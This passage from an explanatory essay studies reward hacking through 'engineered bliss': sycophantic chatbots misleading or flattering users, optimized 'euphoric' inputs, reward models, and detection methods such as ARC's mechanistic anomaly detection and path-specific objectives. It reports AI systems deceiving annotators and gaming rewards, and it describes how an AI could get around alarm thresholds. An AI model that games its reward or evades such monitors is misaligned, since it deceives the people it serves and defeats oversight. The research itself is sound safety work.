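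All the users were simulated, and the chatbots were small by present standards, although the researchers found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters. They cite a study from the same period in which Wen and colleagues used real people and found that training on human feedback could lead a model to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. Misleading annotators is less serious than encouraging drug use, but the finding makes it harder to dismiss the whole problem as a product of the simulation.

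### A wellbeing score for language models

User ratings measure approval, which is only a rough guide to wellbeing. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* project, Richard Ren and colleagues (2026) optimized inputs for an explicit wellbeing score. The score measures language models' wellbeing, not people's. It tracks what the researchers call functional wellbeing, the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others are bad, but it doesn't establish that the model feels anything.

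The philosopher Iwan Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains how the score works. The researchers gave a model two transcripts, presented as conversations it had taken part in, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They repeated this for many pairs and used the answers to give each experience an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which allows for inconsistent choices. The standard formula for a model of this kind is

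P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. It plays the same role as the Bradley–Terry formula for human comparisons. In the project's published scores, positive personal reflection gets +2.30 and debugging code gets +0.70. If both had a standard deviation of 1, a figure chosen here for illustration, the model would pick the first about 87% of the time. The scale also has an estimated zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules score −1.63.

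The researchers tested 56 models and checked whether other behaviour matched the scores. They asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7, and across 42 models these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores from comparisons. When given a way to end a conversation, models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores, though this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others.

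Iwan Williams argues that none of this establishes even a functional equivalent of pleasure. A model might end a conversation or report feeling sad because it has learned that the topic is inappropriate. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised the possibility that the model is playing a character who has feelings (quoted in Gioino 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, *Fortune*). The argument about bliss requires only that the score comes from learned preferences and that someone can optimize for it.

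### Inputs that push the score up

Ren and colleagues created "euphorics", inputs optimized to be as attractive to a model as possible. For text, they used reinforcement learning to find descriptions the model would prefer. For images, they started with random coloured dots and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase the model's preference for the image.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an independent online guide to the research, reports that for one model, the image's score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after roughly 75 of 500 steps, and settled near +4.5. The guide also reports that when researchers mixed euphoric images with 644 written descriptions, the images ranked above at least 97% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

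Other measures improved too, although the researchers had optimized only for choices between pairs. The guide reports that average self-rated happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and that the tone of the models' writing became more positive. On a fixed set of conversations, the share that produced a clearly negative experience fell from 20.7% to 3.7%.

In a further test, a model repeatedly chose among four options without being told which images each led to. One led to euphoric images, one to unpleasant optimized images, and the other two to good and bad natural images. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

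Whether an input looks strange depends on the person or model judging it. The Center for AI Safety gives an example of a text euphoric that describes sunlight through leaves, children laughing, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. Each of these pleasant things is ordinary, though the list is unusually dense. Many human annotators would also rate such an afternoon highly. The Center's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports on models that preferred cosy afternoons to curing cancer, and few annotators would agree with that preference.

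The images look like coloured static to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiling faces and a woman holding a laughing baby. A detector that worked on the pixels could probably flag the static easily, while one that worked only on the models' descriptions would receive descriptions of familiar, cheerful pictures. Nobody appears to have compared the two, and the models' internal features might contain signs of the static that their descriptions leave out. Still, the images illustrate how a model can describe a very strange input in ordinary terms.

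An alarm for extreme wellbeing scores could catch euphorics, because a score of +4.5 is higher than the best natural image achieved. The happiness rating would be less useful, because 6.5 out of 7 is high but possible without a euphoric.

Standard ability tests would not have helped because, according to the guide, the images caused no meaningful drop in performance on knowledge, maths, coding or following instructions. When used as a reward, the images did make models slightly more likely to comply with unsafe requests, usually by less than five percentage points.

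A second model would probably be a better check. An image optimized for one model had little or no effect on others, so different models would be likely to disagree about it. An ensemble could therefore help catch errors peculiar to one model, though not errors that all the models share.

Iwan Williams considers euphorics "more like superstimuli" than drugs, because they are unusually attractive inputs and do not directly alter a model's internal state. He proposes a test closer to drug use, in which a model could press buttons that raised or lowered the internal activity thought to represent pleasure. If it kept pressing the button that raised this activity, it would resemble the rats that stimulated their own brains.

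### Correcting a mistake after release

None of these systems acted directly on a human mood system. The chatbots produced words, and the euphorics changed a model's input. These cases are therefore evidence of how tests fail under optimization, but they can't show what a record of lasting human bliss would contain.

The GPT-4o case also differs from engineered bliss in what happens after tests miss the problem. OpenAI monitored early use of the new model, and by Sunday, three days after the release began, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Users could recognize the flattery, and nothing in the update stopped them from objecting to it.

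People in engineered bliss would be much less likely to object. Their feedback would improve after the change, so a company that relied on it would judge the release a success. Friends and relatives might complain, but reversing the change would take away a happiness that the people themselves might want to keep, as the German patient did when he asked for a higher voltage.

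## Surveys on whether the source of happiness matters

An AI with route-keyed caution would ask before making someone happy in a new way. Asking is most useful if people care how happiness comes about. If they don't, they would usually approve, and asking would mainly help check for side effects. Philosophers have surveyed people on a similar question since about 2010, mostly to find out whether ordinary intuitions count against hedonism.

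### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought people would refuse to spend their lives this way because they want to do things and not just feel as if they are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have built.

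In 1989 Nozick added an example that doesn't involve a machine. Few parents would wish their children a happy life that depended on deception, with friends who only pretended to admire their work and a spouse who was secretly unfaithful. He concluded that we want happiness to be "a fitting response" to our lives. He did not object to machine pleasures in limited doses.

The experience machine differs from engineered bliss because it gives people false beliefs. Someone with a bliss implant could know where they were and still see their friends, so a person might refuse the machine because of the illusion but accept the implant. Nozick's point about a fitting response applies to both, since the implant would keep the person happy whatever happened.

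### What happens when the choice is reversed

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 84% preferred reality. Their explanations suggest that many had reasons other than valuing reality itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused disregarded part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people.

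Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010 by telling students that they had been living in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. About 24 students received each version.

| What reality would be like | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Life in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| A life not at all like the one they had known | 59% |

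De Brigard attributed these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. The prison result is poor evidence for this, because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. Yet the only result in the Internet Encyclopedia's summary is the 13% who chose to leave in that version. The Monaco result is better evidence, but it comes from 24 people, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

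People also have a reasonable motive for staying. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) recounts the philosopher Basil Smith's objection that De Brigard's participants would lose everyone they knew if they left. Smith put a similar scenario to a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. About 80 students were asked what would be best for Boris himself, and 54.5% chose the machine, compared with 16% who chose it in Nozick's original scenario.

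That is a large shift, but several things had changed at once. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 percentage points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to making both options equally familiar. Only the last change directly tests status quo bias. In one run of that comparison, 60% of 124 students recommended the machine when both options were equally familiar, compared with 48% of 93 when they weren't. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

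In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr cites a finding that some people who reject the experience machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. This matters for reward models because annotators normally judge other people's lives. An AI trained on their judgements might therefore give people something that some annotators would not want for themselves.

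### Friends, and equal amounts of pleasure

Weijers later surveyed American adults online. Of 140 people offered a permanent place in a machine, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of them said they should accept. Much of the apparent attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people, which would not be a reason to refuse an implant that left friendships intact.

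The machine in these surveys also offered far more pleasure than reality. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) rewrote the story about Boris so that both lives were equally long and happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. A hedonist who was only 99% sure of hedonism might choose reality, since they would lose nothing by it and reality might be worth something. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 participants said in their explanation that the choice made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. These explanations are decent evidence that people value reality, but they don't show how much pleasure people would give up for it.

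### Pills and a world of pure pleasure

In 2018, Hindriks and Douven tested a case closer to engineered bliss by replacing the machine with a pill. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that 29% of participants chose pleasure from the machine and 53% chose it from the pill. The pill would change how people felt but not how they perceived the world, so they would stay in contact with reality and lose only the fit between their feelings and their circumstances.

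About half the participants were apparently willing to accept that loss. But unlike the machine, the pill involved no illusion, and swallowing a pill is much more familiar than floating in a tank. To tell which difference mattered, researchers would also need to offer a pill that caused illusions and a machine that didn't.

People reacted very differently to the idea of a whole world in bliss. In 2021 Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant, heroin-like high. Only 5.3% said this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Participants may have rejected it out of disgust or moral disapproval, or because they imagined the experience would become boring. Inglis's study also differs from the pill study in too many ways for a direct comparison. But an AI that maximized everyone's happiness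 would bring about something closer to Inglis's future than to a pill that people could turn down.

### Whether people call it happiness

In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues kept a character's feelings the same and changed the reason for them. In one story, a nurse called Sarah feels good almost every day, rarely feels bad and is highly satisfied with her life. Some participants read that she feels this way because she gives sick children vitamins, and others read that it is because she poisons them.

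The researchers excluded anyone who didn't accept that the person in the story felt good and was satisfied. Across three stories, the remaining 269 participants rated their agreement that the person was happy at 6.34 out of 7 for good people and 5.44 for bad ones. Other participants read both versions and gave similar ratings, 6.48 and 5.63. Experts on happiness showed about the same effect as everyone else.

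This is the closest existing test of whether annotators would change their ratings after learning the cause of a good mood. The cause did change participants' ratings, but by less than one point, even for a nurse who murders children. In *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) note that participants still rated the bad characters as happy, well above the midpoint of 4. They suspect the ratings were lower because participants believed such people must be suffering inwardly, whatever the story says. Two further studies by Barlassina and co-authors found that people call someone happy if and only if they read that the person feels good most of the time.

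*The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes an experiment by Dan Haybron about a man who believes his life is going well when it is a catastrophe. Participants said he was happy but lacked wellbeing. Annotators asked which of two people was "happier" could therefore favour the person in engineered bliss, even if they thought the other person had the better life.

### Two explanations, and the hedonist's reply

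People who refuse the experience machine may value reality and achievement, as Nozick believed, or they may distrust anything unfamiliar and would be content with the machine once they were in it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still favours the second explanation and adds that people may be averse to risk.

Hedonists use the conflicting survey results to argue that the intuition against the experience machine is unreliable. Stevenson (2018) explains in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that they cite these results as evidence that the intuition is not widespread. De Lazari-Radek and Singer offer another explanation for why people prefer a real life to an equally pleasant one in the machine. A real life can help other people, so moral approval may affect judgements that should be only about what is good for the person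 living it.

The surveys fit a compromise that Rowland calls "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism". On this view, contact with reality is good in itself, but a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. This would explain why about 90% chose reality when pleasure was equal, but opinion split almost evenly when the machine was much more enjoyable. Bias probably contributes too, but it doesn't easily explain Rowland's result, because Boris was equally used to both lives.

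The hedonist's reply matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because the model learns from annotators' choices, including any irrational ones. If annotators marked down implants only because implants seemed strange, the model would learn to do the same.

De Brigard's reversed question gives an AI another reason to ask people before changing their mood, since people already in a pleasant state may prefer to stay in it.

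### What labels can teach a reward model

Suppose a record has two parts: x, which describes a person's mood and satisfaction, and c, which says what caused them. If annotators see only x, their choices between records A and B can't depend on the causes:

P(A preferred | x_A, x_B, c_A, c_B) = P(A preferred | x_A, x_B)

With enough data, the model that best predicts the annotators' choices will not depend on c, however strongly they would have objected to an implant.

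| | Model doesn't receive the cause | Model receives the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators don't see the cause** | Scores both causes alike | Learns that the cause is irrelevant |
| **Annotators see the cause** | Learns a blend of their judgements | Can learn that the cause matters |

A reward model that doesn't receive the cause of a mood may barely reflect annotators' lower scores for engineered moods. In a hypothetical example, annotators would give an excellent mood 8 if it had ordinary causes and 5 if it came from an implant. If one in a hundred records of excellent moods involves an implant, the model will score them all at about 7.97.

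Showing the model the cause of a person's happiness but hiding it from annotators could be worse than leaving implants out of the data. A model that has never encountered an implant might treat one as unfamiliar. If developers added thousands of implant records and hid the cause from annotators, the model would learn that implants make no difference to the score, and the alarm would learn to treat implants as normal.

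### A labelling experiment

To test whether showing the cause helps, researchers could write pairs of records that are alike in satisfaction, cheerfulness and complaints. In each pair, one person would be happy because of ordinary events and the other because of a permanent intervention. The researchers would show the causes to a random half of the annotators. If each annotator judged one pair, the study would need roughly 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who favour the ordinary life.

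The earlier surveys suggest several improvements. Annotators should be allowed to rate the two lives as equally good. Some annotators should judge who is happier, and others whose life is going better. The interventions should include pills and implants, each with and without illusions, to separate dislike of an unfamiliar method from concern about losing contact with reality.

The pairs should also include some in which the intervention produces a better mood than ordinary life. Without these, the results could greatly exaggerate how much the cause matters. A reward model trained on Rowland's 73-to-8 split using the Bradley–Terry formula would score the real life 2.2 points higher. But the same split could come from people who prefer the real life only when both options are equally pleasant, and who would give it up for slightly more pleasure.

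With the extra pairs, researchers could fit

log odds that A is preferred = r(x_A) − r(x_B) + δ(c_A − c_B)

where c is 1 for an engineered cause and 0 for an ordinary one, and δ measures how much the cause changes the score. Suppose each point of satisfaction adds 0.5 to r and δ is −1. An implant would then have to raise satisfaction by two points to make up for being an implant. If it raised satisfaction from 7 to 9.5, the model would predict that 56% of annotators prefer the engineered life. An AI that maximized this reward would still choose bliss, even though the model had correctly learned that annotators dislike the cause.

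The researchers could then train one reward model on each group's labels, give both models the causes, and test them on a method neither had encountered, such as a gene therapy for permanent happiness. If the model trained with visible causes scored implants low but rated the gene therapy as highly as an ordinary good life, it would have learned to recognize particular devices without learning what annotators disliked about them.

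## Caution based on how the reward comes about

A reward model that has learned to score implants lower can still favour an implant that improves mood enough. Caution based on how the reward comes about doesn't depend on whether the mood gain outweighs the penalty, because any new way of reaching a high score triggers the caution, however high the score is.

The AI therefore needs a way to tell how a score comes about. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares the reasons for a new score with the reasons for scores on trusted examples. Path-specific objectives instead give the AI no credit for reward gained through paths its designers have ruled out.

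### A diamond in a vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Paul Christiano describes a vault that contains a diamond and several cameras, and an AI model that accurately predicts what the cameras will see over the next hour. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report the information it holds.) The owner wants to use the predictions to choose a security plan, but the best-looking prediction might come from a plan under which a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake.

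The model would predict the same pictures in both cases, but for different reasons. Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. During the robbery, it looks the same because the robber copied its appearance.

Christiano argues that even a replica perfect to the last atom would appear on camera for an abnormal reason. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because everyday disturbances are too weak to move them. Here the disturbance was enormous, but the robber had carefully engineered it to leave the arrangement unchanged.

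Engineered bliss resembles the perfect replica more than the fake, because the happiness is real and only its origin is abnormal.

### How much the normal reasons explain

ARC states the problem in terms of a function f that takes an input x and returns a number. In the vault, f combines the AI model with a question about its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. D is a set of trusted examples, and E[f] is the average of f over them. For a new input x*, the difference from the average is

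f(x*) − E[f]

The task is to work out how much of this difference comes from the reasons f varies within D and how much comes from new reasons.

For wellbeing, x could be a plan together with what the AI knows about a person, and f(x) could be the wellbeing score the AI predicts. The input matters. If f received only a record of the person's mood, a blissful week and an ordinary good week with the same record would lead to the same computation, so no check on the reasons could tell them apart. But a plan to implant an electrode and a plan to find someone a better job are different inputs. The AI has to work out what each plan would lead to, and its reasoning can differ even if it predicts the same mood record for both.

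As ARC points out, a model may handle an outlier normally and an ordinary-looking input abnormally. Suppose someone moves to a research station in Antarctica and loves it. Few training records would resemble theirs, so an alarm that responds to unusual states might well go off. But they are happy because of close friends and absorbing work, and the model could predict their happiness from those facts in the usual way. With engineered bliss, by contrast, the mood record looks ordinary but the reason for the mood is new.

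A simple way to look for unusual reasons is to check whether the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, are outliers. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, says this check treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the output much more than others. He adds that it may miss an anomaly that isn't a linear function of the activations.

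ARC hopes instead to find the features that causally explain why a model earns a high reward on D, and use only those features to predict its reward on x*. If they are enough to predict the high reward, the model is behaving normally. Otherwise, something else must have produced the reward, and the system flags x*.

ARC's approach could avoid a problem with the filtered reward models described earlier, which may discard information about implants because it never helped to predict a preference. The features selected in ARC's approach can also leave out the implant, but the alarm would still go off because the full model predicts a very happy person and the selected features don't.

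### Looking for an explanation that fails

A high score on D usually has many causes, and the designers may not know which of them are bad. ARC's procedure allows for this:

1. Find an explanation of the model's behaviour on D.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of this behaviour that could have bad causes.
3. Look for a part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D but does not account for x*.
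4. If there is such a part, flag x*.

In one comment under the post, Christiano (2022) reverses the last step, so that the system flags x* if it can't find such a part. This appears to be a slip, because the post and his other replies follow the version above. Erik Jenner, who works on practical versions of the method, also describes flagging an input if any such explanation is found. Flagging in this case is cautious because if a few reasons could be missing from the explanation without much effect on D, those might be the bad ones, and the AI shouldn't rely on them.

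In the simplest case, each high score has exactly one reason, and reason k accounts for a share pₖ of all the cases in D. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if

sum of pₖ over S ≥ (1 − ε) × (sum of all pₖ)

Suppose, with invented figures, that relationships account for 45% of the high wellbeing scores in D, work and hobbies for 35%, good health for 19.5% and euphoric drugs for 0.5%. Let ε be 1%. The first three reasons cover 99.5% of the cases, so they form a plausibly good set. They don't explain why a plan to keep someone permanently drugged would score highly, so the system flags that plan. Without work and hobbies, the remaining reasons would cover only 65%, so every plausibly good set must include work and hobbies, and a plan for a better job passes.

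The result depends on how clean the trusted data is. If euphoric drugs accounted for 2% of the high scores, leaving out those cases would keep only 98% of the high scores, below the required 99%, so the system would accept drug-induced euphoria as normal. Raising ε to 3% would solve this but create false alarms. If singing in choirs also accounted for 2% of the high scores, the system would flag a plan that made someone happy by finding them a choir. ARC considers these false alarms manageable.

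ARC wants the parts of an explanation to be like the terms of a sum. If the search could drop individual cases instead of whole reasons, it could always leave out the new plan, and the system would flag everything.

A system needs a way to measure whether two outputs have the same reasons. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes influence functions, which measure how much a model's handling of two examples depends on the same parameters. If the prediction that an implant will make someone happy depended on parameters that hardly affect any trusted example, the system would treat the prediction as anomalous.

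### A better job and an implant

Suppose the average wellbeing score in D is 5 out of 10. The AI is considering two plans for the same person, a better job and a permanent bliss implant, and it predicts a score of 7.5 for each, a gain of 2.5 over the average. These figures and the breakdown below are invented.

| Source of the increase | Better job | Engineered bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.1 |
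| Interesting work and achievement | 0.8 | 0 |
| Money and security | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sleep and health | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Not explained by life circumstances | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **2.5** |

Ordinary paths through life circumstances account for 2.4 of the job's 2.5 points (96%). They account for only 0.2 of the implant's 2.5 points (8%), perhaps through the better sleep and friendships that come from being happier. If the AI must ask a human whenever ordinary paths account for less than 50% of an increase, it will ask about the implant but not the job. An alarm based only on the final scores would treat the two plans alike, and the models in an ensemble might agree equally closely about both.

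Any threshold between 8% and 96% would separate these two plans, but an AI that searches for high scores could get around it by combining them. If the effects add up, the job and the implant together raise the score by 5 points. Ordinary paths explain 2.6 of those points (52%), so the combined plan passes the 50% threshold even though it includes the implant.

A limit on the number of unexplained points would work better. With a limit of 1 point, the job would pass with 0.1, while the implant alone would fail with 2.3 and the combined plan with 2.4. The limit would have to apply to the total from all of the AI's interventions. Otherwise, the AI could reach the same result through a series of smaller changes to the person's mood.

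Real contributions rarely add up so neatly. An implant might make dull work feel fascinating, so some of its effect would appear in the table as enjoyment of work. That enjoyment would have to be traced back to the implant in the breakdown.

### Which link has to be normal

A plan normally affects someone's circumstances, which affect their mood, which affects their survey answers and facial expressions. A faked survey breaks the link between mood and answers, while an implant leaves that link intact but bypasses the one between circumstances and mood.

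*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) describes a way to distinguish measurement errors from changed mechanisms in data by treating them as different interventions on a causal graph. If an unusual value still has its normal relationship with everything it influences, it probably came from a changed mechanism, not a faulty measurement. For example, if someone is far happier than their circumstances would predict, and their survey answers, expression and sleep all fit that mood, the mood itself probably has a new cause.

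ARC mainly wants to catch sensor tampering, so its method can sometimes accept a new cause of good readings. Suppose cameras and a pressure plate both monitor the diamond. ARC suggests tracing both readings back to their common cause, which is the diamond being safe. The method could then accept a new defence against robbers, because the defence produces good readings by keeping the diamond safe.

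This refinement would not catch engineered bliss. If the two sensors are a satisfaction survey and a smile, their common cause is the person feeling good, and an implant affects both sensors by making the person feel good. To catch it, designers would need either to add a sensor for something other than mood, such as whether the person's feelings fit what is happening to them, or to require that the mood itself arise in a normal way.

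### Removing credit for a path

Designers can remove the AI's incentive to use a particular route to reward, rather than raise an alarm. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from "delicate state", a part of the world that is easy to harm by deliberate manipulation and for which it is hard to specify a good reward. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs an AI should promote, but they may not want it to change people's beliefs to earn reward either.

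The method uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An AI can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its reward. In simplified notation, let a be the action the AI is considering, ā a default action, and Z the delicate state. The AI receives

credit for a = U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is what the delicate state would have been under the default action. The AI gets credit for whatever else its action achieves, but changing Z earns it nothing.

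Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. It still responds to changes in the delicate state, here the person's position, so it takes the short path if the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason.

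The researchers also simulated a system that recommends articles. Users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them, so the system could get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. Treating those tastes as delicate made them change less during training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But tastes still drifted, even when the recommendations were random.

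That drift shows a limit of the method, which removes the incentive to change something but doesn't prevent changes that happen as side effects. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the delicate state must also be stable, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to damage it. Engineered bliss may be a favourable case, because an AI is unlikely to give someone a permanent bliss implant by accident.

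To apply the method to wellbeing, designers could remove credit for any direct effect of the AI's actions on the brain systems that produce mood. In the invented example, the job would keep at least 2.4 points and the implant only 0.2. The AI would then choose the job without needing an alarm, but it wouldn't ask the person whether they wanted the implant.

Deciding which paths to block is difficult. If the designers block only direct effects, the AI could persuade people to order implants for themselves, because it would be acting through their circumstances and decisions. Farquhar and colleagues' design also blocks indirect effects on the delicate state. That would close the loophole, but the AI would no longer get credit for a job that improved someone's mood in an ordinary way. Designers would need a more detailed diagram that separates a person's decision to have an implant from the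 rest of their circumstances.

The amounts of credit are also hard to measure. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify them, except for effects over a single step. Researchers would need to know what would happen if someone's circumstances developed as though they had taken the job while their mood developed as though they hadn't, and no one can both take the job and not take it. A simulation can supply an estimate, and even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive as long as the AI's action can't affect the value it assumes for the delicate state.

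Designers who use a path-specific objective have to say in advance which part of the world is delicate. With mechanistic anomaly detection, they only have to supply trusted examples, and the method could in principle catch a route to high reward that nobody had thought of. But it relies on a definition of "reason" that researchers don't yet have.

### Whether one explanation could fit both cases

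Ramana Kumar, commenting on Christiano's post, worried that the normal explanation might still apply after a robbery. The explanation describes the model's internal workings and doesn't directly mention diamonds. Part of the model might seem to represent that objects stay where they are, but only behave that way on the trusted examples. If the same part produced the prediction during a robbery, the system would detect nothing unusual.

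Christiano answered that the method considers every part of the explanation that accounts for the trusted examples. Some of these parts may also account for the robbery, but a single one that doesn't is enough for the method to flag the robbery. He doubted that Kumar's scenario was possible, though he said a more precise answer would need a clearer notion of explanation. He asked for concrete counterexamples.

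A similar worry applies to bliss. A good job and an electrode might both make someone happy by increasing activity in the same brain systems. An explanation of the happiness that starts with that activity would fit both cases. To distinguish them, the explanation has to go further back and include the events that normally cause the activity.

Christiano suggests how to find such a part in another reply. Vikrant Varma, another commenter, imagined a model that considers deceiving people on every trusted example and always decides against it, so deceptive reasoning is part of the normal explanation. Christiano pointed out that because the decision never varies on these examples, part of the explanation can replace the decision with a fixed "tell the truth" and still account for all of them. That part stops working when the model decides to lie, so the system flags the lie.

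The same step could expose an implant. In the trusted examples, no device controls anyone's mood, so a part of the explanation that assumes this is always so will predict every trusted score correctly. For the implant plan, that part will predict an ordinary mood while the full model predicts bliss, and this gap will trigger the alarm.

Nobody in the training data has an implant, which is why ordinary reward learning can ignore one and why this method can detect it. Detection works only if the AI has learned elsewhere what implants do, for instance from medical texts, and represents the device separately from other causes of a good mood. If it uses a single internal quantity for "anything that makes people happy", holding that quantity fixed would also spoil its predictions for the trusted examples.

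Kumar later argued that nothing could count as a counterexample to the method, because a model that knows the diamond is gone is by definition not predicting a safe-looking diamond for the usual reason. Christiano replied that people can look for cases in which a model intuitively knows the difference between a safe diamond and a missing one, but no explanation separates the two. Once researchers can find explanations, they can also test the method on known cases, such as a model with a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.

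### Prime numbers and Carmichael numbers

Two mechanisms might differ and still be too hard to tell apart. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a, dividing aⁿ by n and seeing whether the remainder is a. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail after a few tries. For example, dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2, so 15 can't be prime.

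A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes for a different reason, which is that it has no smaller factors except 1.

Christiano compares the test to sensors that show smiling faces. A prime corresponds to a happy human, and a Carmichael number to tampering that makes the sensors show smiles. Carmichael numbers are rare, so a random search would seldom find one. But if an AI needs a number that passes the test and also has some property that primes hardly ever have, it might find a Carmichael number.

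The comparison also applies to bliss, although the smiles would be genuine. If an AI looks for a plan that makes people happy and also keeps them at peak happiness for life, ordinary good lives will rarely qualify, so the extra requirement pushes the search towards implants.

Better tests can distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers. The Rabin–Miller test looks for a number other than 1 or −1 whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, which is impossible if n is prime. For 561, it can find 67, because 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. However, people knew the Fermat test for centuries before they had an efficient test that could tell primes from Carmichael numbers. An AI could similarly learn to predict happy faces without learning to tell which mechanism produced them.

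Christiano knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms were impossible to tell apart efficiently. He still found the claim that no such case exists striking, and guessed there was roughly a 20% chance that some formal version of it is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. This mathematical claim is very general, and the method could still work in many practical cases even if the claim is false.

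Engineered bliss may be one of the easier cases to detect. To plan an implant, an AI has to work out where the electrode goes and what it does, so its reasoning already contains the information that distinguishes this plan from one to find the person a better job. A Carmichael number has no comparably obvious feature that distinguishes it from a prime.

Christiano suggests making it harder to tamper with the sensors than to do the intended task, in case distinct mechanisms can't always be told apart. This wouldn't help with engineered bliss, because the sensors' readings would be correct.

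### Tests on language models

The most informative tests so far used language models deliberately trained to have quirks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a question came with a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another group, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

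The researchers trained detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names from both groups that weren't in the training data. Using unseen names mattered because in an earlier version, with only two names, the detectors could do well by recognizing the name. Using more names made detection harder for most tasks.

Most of the detectors looked for unusual activations. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and another compared each example with its nearest neighbours among the trusted ones. Others estimated which parts of the network had affected the answer. Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random Bob example as more suspicious than a random Alice example, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

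| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Positive or negative text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was excellent for arithmetic but often close to chance on other tasks, and no detector worked for every model and task. The best detector that had seen only trusted examples averaged about 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Access to unlabelled test examples raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.79.

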